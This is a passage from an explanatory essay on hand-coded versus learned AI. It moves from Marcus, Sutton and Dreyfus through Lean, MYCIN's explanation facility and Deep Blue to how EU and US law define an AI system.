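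Some of Marcus's evidence is out of date. He quoted GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which gave seventeen as the number of frogs on a log after two of six leave and three join. Current models do such sums easily. A simpler experiment, which he first reported in 1998, has held up better. He trained a basic neural network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. It copied new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it produced 1110. The last digit had always been 0 in training, so the network had learned to output 0 there. A program with the hand-coded rule f(x) = x copies every number correctly, including ones nobody has tested.

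Marcus therefore wants hybrids that combine learned networks with explicit rules and symbols. One of his examples is AlphaGo, which used networks with a tree search and played worse without the search. But search is also one of Sutton's two general methods for using computation, whereas Marcus counts the search tree as a symbolic structure that the program handles by explicit rules. Both sides can cite the success of AlphaGo or Stockfish as evidence, so it cannot settle the argument.

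Researchers disagree about how much knowledge people should write in by hand. Sutton told *Nature*, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs the most promising route to systems that reason reliably. The best results for hybrids in the Scientific American article come from Jiayuan Mao, who used a network to recognize coloured objects and a symbolic program to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A network alone needed 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy, while the hybrid needed a tenth as many. However, the concepts in this task are easy to define. Cyc, which tried to encode common sense as a whole, fared much worse.

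### Fast fruit flies

Researchers used to call chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that biologists studied to learn much of what they know about genes. John McCarthy, who had criticized MYCIN's lack of common sense, thought competition had spoiled the comparison. Reviewing a book about Deep Blue in *Science* in 1997, he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding flies to race, which would have produced some science, but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

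In *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the historian Nathan Ensmenger argued that the choice of chess shaped the whole field in ways nobody had planned. Tournaments rewarded refinements of minimax search, and programmers pursued these and neglected questions about how people think.

If McCarthy and Ensmenger are right, the history of chess supports Sutton less than it seems to. Tournaments show which method won on the machines of the day, but hardly anyone after the 1970s put the same effort into rival methods, so it is unknown what those methods could have achieved. But competition between programs also produced the measurements that make chess useful as evidence, and later game programs led to methods that worked elsewhere. DeepMind, for example, adapted AlphaZero's training to mathematical proof.

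### What experts cannot put into words

Sutton explains the limits of hand-coded knowledge mostly in terms of time and computing power. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought the problem was the knowledge itself. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that programs left out essential forms of human thinking, such as a background awareness of the whole situation and a sense of which details matter.

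Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, later applied this to expert systems. In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, they argue that rules are for beginners. A novice at chess learns the values of the pieces and a rule for when to exchange them. With practice, the player starts to recognize a weakened king's side, which nobody can define exactly, and later chooses a plan and ignores whatever does not affect it. At the highest levels, the player sees what to do without consulting rules. A knowledge engineer who asks such an expert for rules will therefore get something cruder than the expert's skill. Feigenbaum had met specialists who accepted a rule he suggested and then added that, after enough cases, you see it isn't true. He worried that knowledge would turn out to be "ten thousand special cases".

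Dreyfus accurately reported that one early chess program had lost to a ten-year-old. According to Martin and Williams (2025) in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, this report gave rise to the popular story that he had predicted no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. He accepted that computers could play chess in principle but classed the game as uncomputable in practice. As Martin and Williams reconstruct his argument, a program would have to follow every line of play to the end, find a shortcut like the arithmetic test for Nim, or discard moves using rules taken from experts, and Dreyfus thought none of these would work.

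Martin and Williams suggest that Deep Blue's extended book gave it another way, since the book drew on grandmaster games without turning them into general rules. But the book helped only in the opening. Dreyfus's more important omission was full-width search to a limited depth, with a rough score for the positions reached. This method needs neither a complete tree nor an expert's ability to spot good moves. On chess, Dreyfus deserved the criticism of Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who, according to Daily Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, had accused him of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as proof that none existed.

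Dreyfus was closer to the truth about expertise. MYCIN showed that written rules could match specialists in a narrow field, but his stages of skill explain well why chess masters could not dictate their judgment to a programmer. AlphaZero's network acquired comparable judgment from practice. Neural networks run on digital computers, though Dreyfus had expected acquiring such judgment to require a wholly different kind of computer, modelled on the brain.

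### Do language models fit?

Martin and Williams liken the extended book to language models. Both draw on records of what skilled people did, so nobody has to extract the rules behind their actions. This is learning by the usual definition, but the program learns from human knowledge.

In an interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation but also called them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to run short of text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience. This has already happened in games. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, and AlphaZero surpassed it without using any.

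The parallel may not hold for language. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) points out that a game program can generate unlimited data, choose which positions to practise, and get a reliable result every time. Text, by contrast, has to be written by people, and its quality depends on their motives. The post concludes that a program which models human knowledge will always need people to supply that knowledge. For example, if a word's meaning changes, the program cannot learn the new meaning from self-play.

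Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, defends starting from human text. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy replied to Sutton that animals do not start from nothing either, because evolution has already shaped their brains.

Language models support Sutton's lesson in the sense he meant in his essay, which was about researchers who write their own understanding into a program. Nobody wrote the rules of English grammar into a language model. However, the models do not support the stronger idea that a program can do without human knowledge. Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an observation about seventy years of research and might not apply to the next seventy.

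Marcus welcomed Sutton's doubts about language models. In *Game over for pure LLMs* (2025), he wrote that they agree about the problems but less about the remedies, since Sutton would rely more on reinforcement learning and Marcus more on hybrids and built-in constraints.

### Learned proposals, hand-written checks

In the same interview, Sutton made an exception for mathematics. He argued that a language model has no way to tell whether what it says in a conversation is right, but that in mathematics it can have a real goal, finding a proof. Software called a proof checker can then determine whether it has succeeded.

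Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a widely used one. Here is a complete theorem in it:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the claim that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers. The part after it is the proof, which here just cites a fact from Lean's library. A small core program, the kernel, uses fixed rules to check that the proof establishes exactly this claim. Lean would reject a proof that cited `Nat.mul_comm` instead, because that fact is about multiplication. People wrote the kernel, and it does not learn.

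Finding a proof is far harder than checking one. A chess player chooses among about 38 moves, but a mathematician can try any of infinitely many formulas. DeepMind's AlphaProof used a learned network to choose which steps to try. It trained on millions of problems, learning from the proofs that the proof checker Lean accepted, much as AlphaZero learned from finished games. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems after people translated them into Lean by hand.

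A bad suggestion from the network wastes time, but it cannot produce a false theorem unless Lean's kernel has a bug. The hand-written part contains only what people can state exactly, and the network supplies the judgment that Dreyfus thought rules could never capture. MYCIN's builders had to write rules for judgment as well, and they had nothing like Lean to check them.

Marcus can call this a hybrid. He told the World Science Festival that the ordinary software now built around language models, such as loops and Python interpreters, is symbolic AI. Sutton can reply that the kernel is like the rules of chess, since it defines success but not how to achieve it. Lean's main library is harder to fit into Sutton's account. Volunteers have written more than 200,000 theorems into it, and both people and AI systems build on them. It is one of the largest bodies of hand-coded knowledge, and it has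 avoided many of Cyc's troubles because its terms have exact definitions and the kernel checks every entry.

People still have to check that a formal claim means what they intend. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, because that number system has no negatives. Someone who forgets this can write a valid proof of a different statement from the one they meant.

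## Are systems that do not learn easier to understand, and does the law treat them as AI?

People can read hand-coded knowledge directly, whether it is the kernel of a proof checker or MYCIN's 500 rules about infections. MYCIN's builders also wanted doctors to be able to question the program during a consultation. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes an example in which the program prompts a doctor to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital.

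Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists what it has already established, which is that the organism is a Gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen. It then prints the rule it is trying to apply. Under that rule, if the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor types WHY again, the program shows the higher-level rule that uses the category to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to see how the program established a fact. It cites Rule 27 for the finding about oxygen, and for the Gram stain it prints "You said so" with the number of the question the doctor answered.

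The program generated these explanations automatically. As it worked, it stored each goal in a tree, along with the rules it had tried and the smaller goals those rules had led to. It moved up the tree to answer WHY and down to answer HOW. The builders made the rules from about 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English, including one that a specialist had just added. The explanations were accurate because they came from the record of what the program had done.

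A consultation printed in Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* shows why a doctor might want this. The doctor types that the patient, J. Smith, is not a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. MYCIN concludes with certainty that Smith's immune system is not suppressed, and infers from that, with equal certainty, that Smith has not received corticosteroids. It therefore drops a rule about the bacteria that tend to infect patients on steroids, without asking about steroids. A doctor who knew Smith was taking steroids could question the program afterwards and find the exact step that was wrong.

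### The reasons behind the rules

William Clancey found the limits of these explanations when he built GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a patient under eight. MYCIN could print the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. The specialists had left the reason out because it is the same for every child. But a doctor needs to know it to weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection that no other available drug will treat.

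Some conditions in MYCIN's rules were misleading to anyone who did not know why they were there. One rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition was there only because the program could assume that a child was not an alcoholic, but a student might conclude that being over 17 makes the infection more likely. Nothing in the rule distinguished the age condition from the medical evidence. The knowledge base did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

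MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. The program tried rules in numerical order, so if it asked about alcohol before steroids, that was because someone had entered the alcohol rule first. The order of the conditions inside a rule often reflected a specialist's strategy, but the program had no record of that strategy.

Clancey showed that some of the missing reasons could be added. He wrote a program that explained 40 rules about bacterial meningitis by relating them to the stages of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcohol rule, it explained that alcoholics can breathe in secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs. *Major Lessons from This Work*, by MYCIN's builders, likewise treats the lack of causal knowledge as a feature of MYCIN and not of rule-based systems in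 general, and identifies the difficulty as building and maintaining the larger set of rules.

A causal explanation also has no natural end. The one for tetracycline soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds, so someone has to decide how much detail a particular listener needs. Specialists often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct. An explanation can also satisfy people without being true. Medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research had since discredited that account, although the sign was still useful. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey no longer thought that explaining a rule proved it correct. He saw the explanation as an after-the-fact account of why someone had written the rule, useful mainly to people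 who wanted to improve it.

### Readable weights, unpredictable moves

Deep Blue's builders could look up any weight in its evaluation function and knew what the machine was designed to maximize, but they could not predict its moves from this knowledge or always explain them. In Horgan's 1996 interview, *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, an IBM spokeswoman suggests that the team explain some of the machine's moves from its first game against Kasparov. Murray Campbell replies that this is hard because each move came from a search of about 20 billion positions. Feng-hsiung Hsu adds that they could see only one line of play, the one the machine predicted.

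One line of play explains very little, because the reason for choosing a move is usually that the others are worse. A complete justification has to include an answer to each alternative. With 38 legal moves per position and perfect move ordering, the alpha-beta formula gives about 6 billion final positions for a search of twelve plies, the depth Deep Blue typically reached. A person could check any single step, since each is a legal move or a simple sum, but nobody could read the whole justification.

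Prediction is even harder, because anyone who could reliably predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, and its builders were far weaker players. Joseph Hoane, one of its programmers, told Horgan that any cheap commercial program could beat him easily. He had seen Campbell, the team's best player, beat the earlier Deep Thought only once in their entire career. The builders could predict some general features of the machine's play, such as that it would not miss a short checkmate, but not which move it would choose in a difficult position.

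Running the machine again did not always help explain a move either. Hsu said that the same program, on the same hardware and in the same position, might behave differently after a restart because it searched in parallel. If one processor finishes a moment earlier, its result can let the others skip different moves, and this small difference can change the final choice. So if IBM had repeated a search from the 1997 match and got a different move, that alone would not have confirmed Kasparov's suspicion that a person had intervened.

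Writing every part of the machine did not keep errors out of it either. According to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), the team discovered a bug three months before the rematch that made Deep Blue register a nonexistent queen when it searched far ahead.

Still, Deep Blue's readable parts were a practical advantage, because its team could find the feature behind a mistake and change its weight between games. Nobody can look up the value of a rook on an open file in AlphaZero's network in the same way. But much of what made Deep Blue hard to predict came from searching billions of positions, which a program can do without learning.

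A chess program that does not learn can still pursue the wrong objective. In the horizon effect, the program gives away pawn after pawn only to delay an unavoidable loss. The programmer wanted it to win the game but used the score a few moves ahead as a substitute, and the program raised that score with moves that hurt its chances of winning. Because people had written both the scoring formula and the search, Hans Berliner could trace the mistake move by move, though removing it was much harder than understanding it.

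### What European law counts as AI

Chung-Jen Tan, who managed the Deep Blue team, told Horgan that "this chess project is not AI". He gave much the same reason as Donald Michie, that people stop calling something AI once they understand it. Whether a program counts as AI used to be mostly a question of taste, but it now has legal consequences in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models but otherwise applies only to software that meets its definition of an "AI system".

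To meet the definition in Article 3(1), a machine-based system must be designed to work with some autonomy and have explicit or implicit objectives for which it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may adapt after people start using it.

MYCIN and Deep Blue easily meet most of these conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, adopted in July 2025, treat the ability to adapt as optional and accept goals that a developer wrote into the program. An expert system is autonomous enough if it produces a recommendation from facts a person has typed in.

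The word "infers" is hard to interpret. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers both machine learning and methods that "infer from encoded knowledge or symbolic representation of the task to be solved". But it excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". MYCIN seems to fit both descriptions, because people wrote all its rules and the program drew inferences from them.

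The European Commission tries to separate AI from basic data processing by looking at technique. In paragraph 39 it counts expert systems and search methods as AI techniques, with early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example. In its view, such systems reason because they apply an engine to knowledge from human experts and reach conclusions about new cases. It also cites an international standard that defines inference as deriving conclusions from known premises, which describes MYCIN's backward chaining well. The Commission classes a database query that lists last month's customers as basic data processing because it only follows fixed instructions.

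The Commission makes the definition less clear by adding that some systems can infer "in a narrow manner" but may still fall outside it, because they have little capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output. One group is "classical heuristics", and the example in paragraph 48 is a chess program that uses minimax and an evaluation function. The Commission writes that such a program "can assess board positions without requiring prior learning from data". Paragraph 55 contrasts self-driving cars with simpler software, including "certain non-AI medical device expert systems".

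The two statements about medical systems can both be true. A program that only looks up a pair of drugs in a list of dangerous combinations might not be AI, while MYCIN, which built chains of conclusions, would be. The Commission does not explain how to tell the two kinds of program apart.

The chess example is harder to defend. Minimax is a search method, and paragraph 39 includes search methods. Not learning from data cannot be the reason for excluding the chess program, because MYCIN did not learn from data either. The chess program's inability to adjust itself is not a good reason, since the Commission treats adaptation as optional elsewhere.

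### The critics

Lawyers and campaigners had complained about such inconsistencies when the Commission first published the guidelines in February 2025. The law firm Linklaters' commentary, *EU*, objects that the term "logic-based" is of little use because all computer programs use logic. It also questions why expert systems should count as autonomous when some just follow rules deterministically.

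The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found a more direct contradiction. Under recital 12, a system's capacity to infer takes it beyond basic data processing, but the Commission wrote that some optimization methods can infer and still do not go beyond basic data processing. In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the council also rejected the idea that many years of established use suggest that a system is only basic data processing, arguing that how long people have used a method should be irrelevant. The Commission kept these passages in the July version.

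The council is right about age. Age would count against minimax, which Shannon proposed for chess in 1950, but neural networks are also decades old. Linklaters compared the test to the old idea that AI is "anything computers still can't do", which is close to Tan's view of chess.

### Would Deep Blue be an AI system?

| Program | For counting it as AI | Against |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | An expert system that reasons from encoded medical knowledge | People wrote all its rules |
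| Deep Blue | Uses search; some weights and opening bonuses came from data | Close to the Commission's own example of a classical heuristic |
| Stockfish 11 (January 2020) | Uses search; developers tuned some weights automatically | The same |
| Stockfish 12 (September 2020) | Its evaluation includes a neural network trained on data | Very little |

MYCIN would probably count as AI, since paragraph 39 describes its type of program almost exactly. Deep Blue would probably not if a regulator relied on the chess example, which is more specific than the general reference to search. But someone could argue that it should count because its extended opening book and pawn-shelter weights were based on data, and the European Commission considers how a system was built as well as how it runs. The Commission also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, so a small amount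 of fitting might not be enough.

The two versions of Stockfish show how odd the boundary of what counts as an AI system is. Both play chess using much the same search, but a change that added about 90 rating points made the later version much more clearly an AI system.

This is not settled law, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The uncertainty hardly matters for chess programs, because the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

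The definition matters more for software that makes decisions about people. For example, the Act treats deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits as a high-risk use, and an agency could do this with a learned model or with hand-written rules. If the rule-based program falls outside the definition, the agency avoids the Act's duties, although a wrongful refusal harms the applicant just as much. Linklaters thought disputes over the definition would be rare because software sophisticated enough for the regulated uses will often clearly be AI. That argument is less convincing for benefits, where much of the job is applying written rules.

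One reasonable argument for treating rule-based and learned systems differently is that an applicant's lawyer can compare a written rule with the law and challenge it, which is much harder to do with a network's weights. But the lawyer can do this only if the agency discloses the rule, and even a readable rule may leave out the reasons for it, as MYCIN shows.

### The 2026 amendments and an American definition

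The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change its definition of an AI system, as the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. Legislators narrowed the meaning of "safety component", which helps determine whether a system is high-risk, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), published in May, refers readers to the Commission's 2025 guidelines for the meaning of "AI system".

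The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 uses a different test. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Deep Blue and MYCIN both fit that description, and the Act has no exception for hand-written rules or classical heuristics. But the definition also refers to systems that perceive an environment and automatically turn their perceptions into models, and a strict reader could object that MYCIN perceived only what a doctor typed. This classification matters less than it does in Europe, because the Act mainly organizes federal research and does not impose duties on companies that sell AI.
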